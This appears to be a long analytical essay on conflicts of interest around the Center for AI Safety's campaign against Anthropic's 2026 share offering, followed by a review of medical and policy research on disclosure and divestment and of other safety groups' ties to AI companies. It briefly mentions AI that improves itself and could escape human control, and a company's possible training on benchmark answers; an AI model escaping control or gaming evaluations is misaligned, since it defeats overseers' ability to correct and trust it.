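The three-sentence *MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI that builds better AI, while warning that it could escape human control. It objects that the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public, although it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation." It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and that people should reject its attempt to gain power.

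CAIS deliberately timed the statement to Anthropic's public offering. The site introduces it as a response to the offering, which is a reasonable time to examine what a company tells investors about safety. Other critics raised similar doubts that week. McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, reported their view that going public would test the company's commitment to put safety ahead of commercial success.

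The timing also meant that criticism could cost Anthropic money. *AISN #86*, an issue of the CAIS newsletter, reports that the offering raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a record (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Companies usually set the price of new shares the evening before trading starts, so 18 November was about the last day bad publicity could lower it. A price 1 percent lower would have left Anthropic with about $800 million less to spend on staff and computing power, which would have helped its competitors.

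The statement seems to have put off few buyers. Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, 17 percent above the offering's valuation. By 28 November its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion, but that drop is too large to attribute to the statement.

Competitors could also have gained if the statement made it harder for Anthropic to hire. Meta and xAI recruit from the same small pool of researchers, though someone who turned Anthropic down over safety concerns would be unlikely to choose xAI.

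### How CAIS described its own part

In its press release, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wrote that it had "today joined a rare coalition of prominent figures" in signing the statement. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks told the newsletter's readers that the statement "was led by CAIS". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), a news report from the day after the launch, also named CAIS as the organiser. The statement's site credits only "a broad coalition of signatories". CAIS appears there in the contact addresses at the bottom and beside Hendrycks's name, the last of about 90 displayed.

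The press release was not false, since an organisation can lead a coalition and also join it by signing. But a reporter who read only the opening could easily have thought that CAIS had joined someone else's campaign. Unlike a signatory, the organiser chooses which company to criticise, what to accuse it of and when to publish, and ties to that company's competitors could sway all of those choices.

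### Who could learn of the advisory roles

The site describes Hendrycks as executive director of CAIS and mentions none of his advisory roles, though it gives past jobs for other signers. It lists Gretchen Krueger as a former OpenAI researcher, Ed Newton-Rex as a former vice president of Stability AI, and Igor Babuschkin as a co-founder of xAI and the head of his current company, River AI. Readers could therefore take Babuschkin's connection to xAI into account, but they could not learn from the site that Hendrycks, whose organisation organised the statement, had been advising xAI that same week.

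The openings of the press release and the newsletter's account do not mention the roles. Constantin identified Hendrycks only by his CAIS title when quoting him on the danger of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good." Barbaro did tell the audience at the DealBook Summit about the roles, which was useful but did not help anyone deciding whether to sign the statement or how much weight to give it.

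One more line beside Hendrycks's name would have been enough to disclose his work for xAI and Scale. This would have done him little harm, since the work had been public for years, and he could have pointed out that he had given up the roles.

### Why he stopped advising

At the summit, Hendrycks said the US midterm elections had shown how strongly voters felt about AI. He thought this gave politicians room to discuss a pause in AI development openly, and he expected 2027 to be a very interesting year for regulation. He said that now "we're going to need a more blunt intervention."

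His proposed pause on the biggest training runs would exempt narrow systems, such as voice models and DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Companies could still sell access to their existing models. They could also make those models more reliable, close loopholes in their safeguards, and help repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

These views would explain why he left. A safety adviser helps a company build its next model more carefully, but Hendrycks now wanted the largest developers not to build one. He had also taken the xAI role because he thought he could do more good by working with a company that would go ahead anyway. Believing that governments could stop all the companies would have given him less reason to work with one.

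However, his opinions had been hardening for some time, and they do not explain why he left on that particular day. In September, Hendrycks (2026) argued in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to create a universe filled with blissful AIs. (Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being.) The article's keywords include Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, but not xAI or Meta. Keywords are weak evidence of favouritism, and Anthropic was an obvious subject because many of its early employees came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which utilitarian ideas are common. Still, he was publicly criticising people at rival companies ten weeks before he gave up his own advisory work.

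The statement is the most likely reason the advisory roles ended when they did. If the director had still been advising xAI and Meta when CAIS published it, the campaign would have looked like a favour to them.

### Whether the exit came soon enough

Hendrycks had a conflict of interest while CAIS was preparing the statement, at least on the wider definition that includes loyalty. He owed CAIS and the public a fair judgment about which company to criticise, but he had working relationships with some of the companies it might have criticised. He had said he held no equity in xAI or Scale, so the conflict was probably not financial, though the terms of his role at Meta are unknown.

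Ending the roles removed those interests from whatever he did next, but not from the choice of target, wording and date, which CAIS had already made. Ethics rules for US federal officials do not apply to nonprofits and cover only certain kinds of official business. Under those rules, a person's past work as a consultant can be a reason to stay out of the client's affairs for a year after the work ends, which is far longer than the gap of a few hours in this case.

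He seems to have acted before anyone objected this time, which was still better than in 2024, when he gave up his Gray Swan shares only after people had complained. It would have been better to leave when CAIS began work on the statement, perhaps in October, when Anthropic's plans to sell shares were already public. But suddenly leaving several companies would have made people ask what he was planning.

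He could also have let someone else at CAIS lead the campaign. Devin Kim, its president, had worked for xAI but was now suing it, so few people would have suspected him of favouring the company. The staff would still have known the director's views, but the person making the decisions would not have been advising a competitor.

Some of his other ties gave him reasons not to oppose Anthropic. The company was a customer of Gray Swan, so his co-founders there could lose business. Jaan Tallinn, a CAIS board member by 2023, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation had funded CAIS, were both early investors in Anthropic.

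### Why the statement named only Anthropic

The site's introduction explains the choice. It acknowledges that "Anthropic and its rivals are racing to build superintelligence" but argues that only Anthropic presents itself as an AI safety company and uses that reputation for commercial and political gain. This is a sensible reason to hold the company to a higher standard, and a person with no ties to its rivals could easily agree with it. But the acknowledgement is not in the three sentences that people signed and that CAIS reproduced in its press release, so someone who read only those sentences would not learn that other companies were racing too.

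The argument also implies that xAI deserved less criticism than Anthropic for behaving worse, because it had never promised as much or had Anthropic's reputation for caution. When xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report in July 2025, Hendrycks defended its testing. In November 2026 he led a campaign against Anthropic for weakening a safety policy that it had at least published. His different treatment of the two companies is the best evidence that his ties influenced him.

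It is not conclusive, because a lot had changed in 16 months. He had moved from supporting technical rules to supporting a pause, and Anthropic had become a far larger company that was selling shares to the public. CAIS also accused Anthropic of telling investors that recursive self-improvement was one of its main advantages, which would worry someone with his views regardless of which company he had advised.

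The charges do not depend on trusting Hendrycks. Anthropic admits much of the first, having warned in its share prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI. According to Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), the company suggested in June that the world might benefit from slower development, provided its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it. Anthropic therefore accepts that the technology is dangerous and continues to build it while others do. The company and its critics agree on these facts but disagree about whether its conduct is reckless.

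The charge about safety pledges is based on Anthropic's February 2026 change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which removed the company's commitments to pause unilaterally. Anyone can verify the change by comparing the old and new versions of the policy.

The charge of "self-serving regulation" is harder to check, because a company can sincerely support a law that also suits it. CAIS accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, discusses a leaked bill that the company had drafted. He found it stronger than an existing proposal, the Frontier Act, in some ways and weaker in others. He doubted that it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. He also credits Anthropic with bold stands and a relatively strong safety culture.

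Anthropic had eventually backed SB 1047, whereas Meta, which Hendrycks later advised, had opposed it. If lobbying against safety laws is a reason to denounce a company, it applied at least as strongly to Meta, although Meta had never presented itself as the safe choice.

His remarks at the summit were less one-sided. He accused Anthropic of having no safety plan, but he also complained that the leading developers assign few people to healthcare because their revenue comes from coding. He exempted only Google, which he is not known to have advised. The pause he proposed would also apply to xAI and Meta. Its effect on competition is hard to predict, because it could either leave them permanently behind the leaders or give them time to catch up while the leaders could not train larger models.

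It could also help Gray Swan, whose products find and block the kind of loopholes he wanted companies to fix during the pause. Critics made a similar argument about SB 1047 in 2024, but under the terms announced that July, he no longer had shares that would gain value.

Another panellist, Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected that enforcing the pause would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

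### The other signers

Babuschkin was the xAI employee whom Hendrycks emailed in 2023, in the exchange that led to the advisory role. The site displays his name among the first five, above the form for new signatures. He now runs another company, but founders often keep their shares when they leave. If he kept his xAI shares, he had a financial interest in a competitor of Anthropic. The site has no information on whether he did.

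Three leaders of the Future of Life Institute, which Musk had helped fund, also signed. But the institute had worried about AI risk for years and had its own reasons to oppose Anthropic's plans. The signers' interests varied widely.

| Signers | Examples | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|
| Founders of rival AI companies | Igor Babuschkin, xAI | Any shares he kept |
| Supporters of open AI models | Thomas Wolf, Hugging Face; Joseph Jacks, OSS Capital | Fewer restrictions on models that anyone can download |
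| Writers and their representatives | Mary Rasenberger, The Authors Guild; Joanne Harris, novelist | Disputes over the use of books to train AI |
| Campaigners against advanced AI | Holly Elmore, PauseAI US; Andrea Miotti, ControlAI | A pause or ban that would cover every developer |
| Academics | Peter Scholze, mathematician; Judea Pearl, computer scientist | None evident |

Supporters of open models had a recent grievance against Anthropic, which, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), was the only leading developer that declined to sign a July letter urging the US government not to restrict such models. Wolf's company hosts open models, so he had a commercial reason as well as a principled one to object to Anthropic's position. PauseAI would presumably like tighter controls on the models Wolf wants to protect, so the two could agree on little besides Anthropic.

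Some signers published their own reasons. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posts on the forum LessWrong as So8res. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), published on the day the shares began trading, he considered the argument that AI companies cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than others. He was unsure whether that could justify building a technology that threatens everyone, but he was confident that anyone who takes on the task must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He argued that Anthropic was not doing so.

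Soares also criticised the way Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, talks about the danger. When the journalist Anderson Cooper asked him in September whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei talked about Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, and insisted that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about the company. Coxon rejected that account almost immediately. On the first day of trading, he joined more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement.

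Safety researchers and campaigners would clearly have criticised Anthropic that week without CAIS, and it is very hard to believe that a group this divided came together to help xAI. The signatories' varied motives make the statement more credible, but they are weaker evidence about the director, because CAIS chose Anthropic as the target before asking most of them to sign.

### Anthropic's response

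Anthropic does not appear to have answered the statement directly. Ten days later, a spokesperson gave Nolan a general defence for an article about the company's break with the safety movement. The spokesperson said the company had tried to create a "race to the top on safety" by showing that a developer could be careful and still succeed commercially. This addressed the accusation of empty branding but not the complaint about the February change to the company's policy.

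The company may have kept quiet for legal reasons, since US securities law limits what a company can safely say around a share sale. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reported in October that Anthropic had warned investors that its views on safety could lead to a political backlash or disproportionate regulation. Three weeks later, CAIS instead attacked Anthropic for not taking safety seriously enough.

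No prominent critic seems to have objected in print that only a few hours separated the director's advisory work from the statement. This is a little surprising, given how quickly people on X found his connection to Gray Swan in 2024. His resignations may have prevented the complaint, or the likeliest critics may not have known about his work for Meta, which had attracted much less attention than his work for xAI.

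### The charge that Anthropic has captured its watchdogs

Hendrycks has made a conflict-of-interest charge of his own. He says other safety groups privately agreed with the criticism of Anthropic but feared losing relationships or funding if they supported it publicly. If he is right, some organisations meant to judge Anthropic have come to depend on its goodwill.

His claim about private conversations is hard to check unless one of the groups comes forward, but the general situation he describes is plausible. For most of its history, Anthropic counted safety researchers and policy experts among its closest allies. Evaluators need the company's permission to study its unreleased models, and some have contracts with it. Moskovitz and Tallinn have also been important funders of AI safety work.

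Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is more likely than any other company to cause everyone's death. His account partly supports the charge, since it suggests that harsh opinions of Anthropic are common in private, but Adler co-founded a body that sets safety standards for AI companies and was willing to be quoted by name.

The statement's displayed signers include the heads of several safety organisations, among them the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the French Center for AI Security. Three weeks before the statement, Amodei had replied to criticism from Nathan Calvin, who worked on SB 1047 for the CAIS Action Fund. Mowshowitz's post covering the exchange also has a section on METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and its questions about the methods behind a risk report. People in the safety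 field could evidently criticise Anthropic in public, although those who run campaigns for a pause had less to lose than those who need access to its models.

A group could also have refused to sign for reasons other than fear. Mowshowitz wrote that a company can be both "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment." Someone who agrees might share most of the complaints about Anthropic and still reject a statement that named no other company. Others may have disliked the statement's tone, or hesitated to join a campaign led by an adviser to Anthropic's competitors, if they knew he was one.

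Hendrycks could test the charge by asking the groups for permission to name them, or by publishing what they told him without their names. Even the number of groups would help, because two nervous organisations would be a much smaller problem than twenty.

His charge also weakens his defence that his advisory roles did not compromise him because he had no equity. If other groups kept quiet about Anthropic to protect a relationship, he could have gone easy on xAI in July 2025 for the same reason, since he might have lost access to the company by criticising it.

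## What research in other fields shows about disclosed, unpaid and divested interests

Evidence can partly answer whether someone with no shares in a company can still go easy on it, and researchers outside AI, mostly in medicine, have studied versions of this question for decades. Hendrycks relied on disclosure, token pay and a lack of equity to protect his independence. Researchers have plenty of evidence on disclosure and money, but much less on access and friendship, which his arrangements left in place.

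### The coin-jar experiment

The best-known evidence against relying on disclosure comes from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), in which students estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from a better-informed adviser. Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same title, gives the details. The 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University each stayed an adviser or an estimator for all six jars. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's written suggestion, then saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away.

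Estimators earned up to $5 for an accurate guess. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, but others had a conflict of interest because they earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Some estimators with a conflicted adviser saw a note disclosing the conflict in large type under the adviser's suggestion, while the rest did not know about it. The experimenters also paid every adviser for an honest private estimate.

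| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

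Advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated by $3.32 over their private estimates when the conflict was secret and by $7.10 when it was disclosed to the estimators. Estimators who were told of the conflict moved about $2.50 further from the advice, but the advice had risen by $4. These estimators made larger errors and earned less, although the drop in earnings was just short of statistical significance.

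Cain and his co-authors suggest that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the estimator to discount what they say, or because they feel free to exaggerate once the estimator has had fair warning. Psychologists call the second effect moral licensing. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, a meta-analysis of experiments, finds strong support for the effect when other people are watching and inconclusive support when they are not. Public advocates usually have an audience, so the inconclusive result for unobserved behavior offers little reassurance about them.

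The jars held $18.16 on average, and students tended to undervalue them. The average guess under disclosure was therefore almost exactly right, even though individual guesses were further off. For this reason, the experiment is better evidence of how disclosure affects advisers than of how it affects their audience.

A second experiment used the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which its 261 participants could judge more accurately. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,500. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,137 when they did not disclose their pay and $255,394 when they had to disclose it in their own handwriting. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reported these results. The psychologist Sunita Sah repeated the main study in 2019. She confirmed that disclosure made advisers exaggerate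 more but found little or no effect on the estimates of the people they advised. When she combined her results with the originals, those people did earn less under disclosure.

These researchers could measure bias because they knew the true values and the advisers' private opinions. In Hendrycks's case, there is no correct amount of testing to compare with what he recommended for SB 1047, and nobody recorded what he would have recommended without a stake in Gray Swan. Cain similarly says that to estimate one adviser's bias, you would have to know how firmly they hold to professional norms and how tempting they find the reward.

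### When disclosure helps

Other experiments found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation, when the people they advised could punish them, or when professional norms put the client first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that these experiments made lying unrealistically obvious. In some, advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value but gave numbers outside it. A doctor who overprescribes a sponsor's drug can usually believe, and plausibly claim, that the patient needed it.

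This is a fair criticism, though Cain was defending his own earlier finding. The article declares no conflicts of interest. Most journals would allow that, because people disagree about whether an author's attachment to past work counts as one.

Hendrycks had a reputation to lose and opponents eager to punish him, which should make disclosure work better. But his advice on AI law was a matter of judgment, so critics had no known range of answers to check it against. The norms of his role were also mixed, because a researcher should report the evidence evenly and a campaigner for a bill is supposed to persuade.

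Whether people follow biased advice also depends on how they learn of the adviser's conflict. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes experiments in which advisers earned a reward if someone chose the worse of two lotteries. When advisers hid this interest, 52 percent of people followed the bad advice, compared with 81 percent when advisers disclosed it themselves. People trusted the advice less after the disclosure, but followed it because they did not want to seem suspicious or deprive the adviser of the reward. In a further experiment, 84 percent complied when the adviser disclosed the interest and 52 percent when a third party did.

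Readers of a policy paper feel little of this pressure, and in the cases of xAI and Scale AI, the press acted as the third party. A legislator hearing a witness in person is in a position closer to that of the people in Sah's experiments. The legislator might find a note from committee staff about the witness's business interests more useful than a disclosure from the witness.

Disclosure can also have almost no effect. Sah and her colleagues ran a trial with about 1,900 patients at the Cleveland Clinic. Before their appointment, some patients received a letter disclosing their doctor's financial ties to industry if those ties were worth at least $20,000. After the appointment, 57 percent of the recipients knew about the ties, but the recipients trusted their doctors as much as other patients did and were no more likely to cancel. Disclosure could probably have a larger effect in a debate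 about AI law, because patients who are ill may not want to look for another doctor, while a politician can more easily consult a second expert.

A disclosure rule might do more good by discouraging people from acquiring conflicts. Sah reports that advisers are more likely to turn down a conflict if they know they will have to disclose it. The evidence from drug-company payments is less encouraging. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* summarises research on US disclosure laws and reports that in states that publish the payments, doctors who took less than $100 received less, while those who took more than $100 received more.

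### How money affects research and prescribing

Cain gives examples from auditing. By 2000 many accounting firms earned more from consulting than from audits, and some sold both services to the same client. Arthur Andersen failed to correct or expose Enron's overstated profits, which ran to hundreds of millions of dollars. Stock analysts at banks that wanted Enron's business did no better. Less than a month before the company filed for bankruptcy, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed it still rated its shares a buy. These cases are famous because they went wrong, so they do not measure bias or show how often a conflicted auditor errs. Congress nevertheless went beyond disclosure in 2002 and barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

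Medicine has better statistics on industry sponsorship. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first figure and low for the second.

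Standard checks of study methods did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies had better blinding, which keeps people from knowing who gets which treatment, but their conclusions matched their own results less often. Companies may also sponsor trials mainly of products that already look promising, which would produce some of the difference without any bias.

Suppose sponsorship caused the whole difference in results and never turned a favourable result into an unfavourable one. If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured the product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Roughly four in five of those 64 would have been favourable without sponsorship. Even a strong average effect is therefore weak evidence about any single case, and the same applies to one person's support for a bill.

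The effect of a financial interest seems to depend heavily on how much room there is for judgment. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, pooled medical reviews and found a much smaller sponsorship effect in randomised trials than in observational studies, where researchers have more choices to make. In observational studies, the odds of a significant result were 22.4 times as high with industry sponsorship. Policy advice leaves even more to judgment, which is a reason to worry when someone drafting or promoting a law has a financial stake in it, although nobody has measured the effect in policy work.

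### Small gifts and token pay

Research on drug companies' gifts to doctors is relevant to whether taking only token pay protects an adviser from bias. *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries* (DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, 2016) covered about 280,000 American doctors. Nearly all the payments it examined were meals, worth less than $20 on average. Doctors who had received a single meal promoting a drug had higher odds of prescribing it over its competitors, by 18 percent for one cholesterol drug and 118 percent for one antidepressant. The increase for the antidepressant was from a very small base, 0.6 percent of prescriptions in its class.

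The study cannot show that the meals caused the prescriptions, as DeJong and colleagues acknowledge. Sales representatives may take lunch to doctors who already like the drug. The prescribing data also covered all of 2013, but the meal data covered only the last five months, so many of the prescriptions came before those meals.

A later review by Mitchell and colleagues strengthens the case that payments affect prescribing. Of the 101 analyses in the 36 studies they examined, 89 linked payments to more or costlier prescribing, according to Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Researchers Review Physician Prescribing Practices Across a Wide Range of Specialties*. *Pharma payments associated with increased prescribing, systematic review finds* (I.M. Matters, 2020) reports that patterns in the timing and size of payments also suggested cause and effect.

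One such meal could cost more than the $13 a year that Hendrycks received from xAI and Scale AI together. The comparison is imperfect, because a meal comes with a sales pitch and a friendly visitor, and the studies do not separate the effect of the food from that of the visit. If the food influences doctors, token pay removes most of the danger, since nobody would change their views for a dollar, but if the visit does, token pay removes very little, because an adviser has far more contact with a company than a doctor has over lunch.

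Individuals also vary around this average. In *No Free Lunch?*, Grennan, Myers and colleagues (2024) found that some doctors respond to payments much more than others and that companies target the responsive ones. A company could choose an adviser the same way, but Hendrycks approached xAI first.

Small sums can also damage trust without changing anyone's judgment. Barrios and colleagues surveyed economists and the American public about research findings, then told them about a conflict of interest. A $10,000 consulting fee reduced trust by 37 percent, and a $1 million fee reduced it by 44 percent. People evidently care more about whether there was a fee than about its size. The survey did not test a $1 fee, which many readers would take as the adviser refusing payment.

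### Access, friendship and prior commitments

In the same survey, trust fell by 52 percent when a company supplied the data for a study and kept the right to review the results, a larger drop than for the $1 million fee. Trust rose by 12 percent when respondents learned that the company had waived that right. These figures measure suspicion, which may be wrong, but they suggest that readers should ask Hendrycks what he had to agree to in return for seeing a company's private safety work, as well as what the company paid him.

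There is less evidence on friendship. Barrios and colleagues found that economists who study competition were less troubled than finance specialists by an antitrust paper from a paid expert witness, but more troubled by a paper on trading from a financial consultant. They seem to have been more lenient about conflicts in their own field. AI safety researchers might likewise be too lenient with a colleague they know. But Barrios and colleagues studied how people judge conflicts, not how far advisers change their advice to please a friend.

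Prior commitments are more clearly associated with advice. In a survey that Sah cites, 79 percent of male surgeons said they would choose surgery if they had early prostate cancer, while 92 percent of radiation specialists would choose radiation. They were choosing for themselves, so fees cannot explain the difference. Training may have shaped their views, or people who already believed in surgery may have become surgeons. Either explanation could also apply to an expert who favours AI testing.

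Admitting a bias can make advice more persuasive. Sah and colleagues studied recorded consultations with more than 250 men at four veterans' hospitals. Among patients whose surgeon mentioned a bias towards surgery, 71 percent had the operation, compared with 26 percent of the others. In a controlled experiment with video clips, the gap was smaller, 74 percent to 65 percent, and viewers took the admission as a sign of expertise. Hendrycks's role as a founder of a testing company could likewise have made him more persuasive to some legislators.

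### Whether unpaid ties are conflicts of interest

In 2005 a Scottish judge weighed expert testimony in a smoker's case against Imperial Tobacco. The company's experts were well paid and the smoker's were unpaid, but the judge thought the unpaid experts were more biased because they had devoted their careers to the subject. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, use the case to warn that attention to beliefs and careers can distract people from financial interests. Bero, who also worked on the Cochrane review, wants to reserve the term "conflict of interest" for interests that a person could in principle give up, that push in a predictable direction and that can spread beyond one individual.

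Bero and Grundy also object on practical grounds to treating opinions as conflicts. They cite an analysis of experts whom the US Food and Drug Administration had excluded from advisory committees over "intellectual" conflicts. Every exclusion led to a decision that favoured industry, and the agency had never excluded anyone for supporting a product. A similar rule in AI policy could exclude the people who worry most about the technology and keep its enthusiasts.

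By contrast, Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2025) argue in *Understanding "interests"* that status, reputation and relationships strongly influence behaviour and often accompany financial interests, so institutions should manage them too. They concede that researchers have studied these interests less than money.

The two sides disagree less about advisory roles than about beliefs. Bero and Grundy accept that a personal relationship can create a conflict of interest, especially for someone in a position of power. *WHO's Attempt to Navigate Commercial Influence and Conflicts of Interest* reaches a similar conclusion from the term's legal meaning, which covers divided loyalties and dual roles but not intellectual commitments. Hendrycks could give up his role at xAI, any bias it created would probably favour the company, and he could spread that bias through CAIS. The role therefore counts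 as a conflict under even a fairly strict definition, whatever it paid.

The director's belief in testing does not count as a conflict of interest, because it is not something he could resign from. His reputation for creating particular tests is harder to classify. Bero and Grundy say that ambition can push a scientist towards either side of a question, which is true of fame in general, but someone who has already published a benchmark has a predictable reason to defend it.

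### How federal ethics rules use divestment

US federal ethics rules concentrate on financial interests, which are easier to identify and remove than non-financial ones. Section 208 of the federal criminal code bars executive-branch employees from taking part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their finances. The law also covers the financial interests of a spouse or minor child and of any organisation the employee serves as an officer, director or employee. An official with such an interest can stay out of the matter, seek a waiver or divest. Regulations exempt small holdings of publicly traded shares, up to $15,000 in many cases, but not shares in a private startup.

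Even if these rules had applied to Hendrycks, they might not have covered his stake in Gray Swan. They cover legislation only when it focuses narrowly on an identifiable group, as a bill for a handful of AI developers arguably does, and they exclude financial effects that depend on speculative events. Since the bill did not require anyone to buy tests from an outside company, an official in Hendrycks's position could have argued that the gain was too speculative to count.

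When an official must sell shares, the Office of Government Ethics can issue a certificate that postpones capital gains tax if the official puts the proceeds into government bonds or diversified funds within 60 days. Nominees for senior posts usually promise in a public agreement to sell within 90 days of confirmation and to stay out of related matters until they have sold. Senior officials must also report most share sales of more than $1,000 within 45 days, so the public can learn when they sold. Nobody has disclosed the date of sale for Hendrycks's shares. An official who gave shares to a spouse would still have a conflict, because the law counts a spouse's shares too.

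An official who divests still has duties under the separate impartiality rule, which imposes the one-year wait after consulting work and also covers former employers and unpaid roles. If a reasonable person would doubt the official's fairness, the official must stay out of matters in which the former client is a party unless the agency gives permission. An unusually large payment from a former employer, above $10,000, can extend this to two years. But the rule applies only to contracts, investigations and other matters with specific parties. An official who had sold all shares in a testing company but still advised it without pay would normally have to stay out of matters involving its contracts, but could work on a law for the whole industry.

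There is little direct evidence that selling an interest restores a person's judgment. Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Research Integrity and Peer Review*, call for researchers to evaluate remedies other than disclosure. The coin-jar study gives a weak reason to doubt that selling works. Advisers who gained from high guesses also gave higher private estimates, even though they were paid for accuracy on those estimates. The difference was small enough to be chance. If it was real, the advisers had partly convinced themselves, and removing the reward later would not necessarily have changed their minds.

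## How other AI safety groups handle ties to the companies they judge

Hendrycks personally held shares and advisory posts. Other organisations that judge AI companies have had ties to them through a funding contract, a board seat, a donor's investments or a team working in a company's offices. Each case raises the questions of what the tie was, who knew about it, what rule applied and what changed.

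### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

The research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred original mathematics problems, in November 2024. Some of the problems would take a specialist days, and the models of the time solved fewer than 2 percent of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 percent. The same day, Epoch revised its paper on the benchmark to acknowledge OpenAI's support. Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems had not known OpenAI was involved.

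OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them and had access to the solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch, wrote on the forum LessWrong in January 2025 that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He called the lack of openness a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the problems.

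A company with the answers could train on them or, less blatantly, pick whichever version of a model scored best on the test. There is no evidence that OpenAI did either. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the o3 score but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test. The public version of o3 scored about 10 percent when Epoch tested it in April 2025. That does not prove cheating, because OpenAI had probably used more computing power in December, the public model was a different version, and the two tests used different sets of problems.

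The contract seems to have been the only rule governing disclosure, and it required secrecy. After the complaints, Epoch published the terms and began preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

Epoch's failure to disclose OpenAI's role in FrontierMath was worse than any known disclosure failure involving Humanity's Last Exam, the benchmark CAIS built with Scale AI. Scale's name was on that exam from the start, and readers could find out that Hendrycks advised xAI, but outsiders could not have discovered OpenAI's role in FrontierMath. However, Epoch admitted its mistake plainly, while Gray Swan conceded only the "appearance" of a conflict when Hendrycks gave up his shares.

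### Zico Kolter's two roles

Kolter co-founded Gray Swan with Hendrycks and joined OpenAI's board in August 2024. A month later he became chair of its Safety and Security Committee, which can delay model releases over safety concerns. By May 2026 OpenAI was a Gray Swan customer. If Kolter kept his shares, he had a financial interest in a supplier to the company whose safety he oversees.

OpenAI mentioned his work for Gray Swan when it announced his appointment, so the tie was public from the start. As a director he has a duty of loyalty to OpenAI, which had said in March 2024 that it was strengthening its conflict-of-interest policy. The normal remedy would be recusal from any decision to buy from Gray Swan. This is much easier for him than it was for Hendrycks, because a purchase is a single decision that other people can make.

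The main work of OpenAI's committee is harder to separate from Gray Swan. Developers cite Gray Swan's evaluations in their safety reports. If the committee relied on one of these evaluations, its chair would be weighing evidence from a company he helped found. It would be hard for him to lead the committee if he stayed out of every such discussion.

There seems to be no public account of whether Kolter has recused himself from anything or sold his shares. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware on new arrangements for the committee. Kolter would sit on the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and attend the for-profit board's meetings only as an observer. This separated him somewhat from OpenAI's commercial decisions but did not affect his tie to Gray Swan.

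Unlike Hendrycks, Kolter made no widely noticed announcement about giving up shares. Critics in 2024 had a reason to focus on Hendrycks, because he was campaigning for SB 1047. Kolter joined OpenAI's board only weeks before OpenAI publicly opposed the bill, which is weak evidence against the idea that Gray Swan's founders planned together to profit from it.

### Jaan Tallinn's investments

Tallinn funds work on AI risk and has also invested in companies that create that risk. In his annual review of his philanthropy, he reported $51 million in grants for 2024, several times the CAIS budget. He formerly sat on the CAIS board, and his early stake in Anthropic is the tie that matters most for CAIS.

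The size of Tallinn's stake in Anthropic is not publicly known. If he still owned 0.1% of the company when it went public, his shares would have been worth $1.5 billion, more than 100 times CAIS's total assets in 2024.

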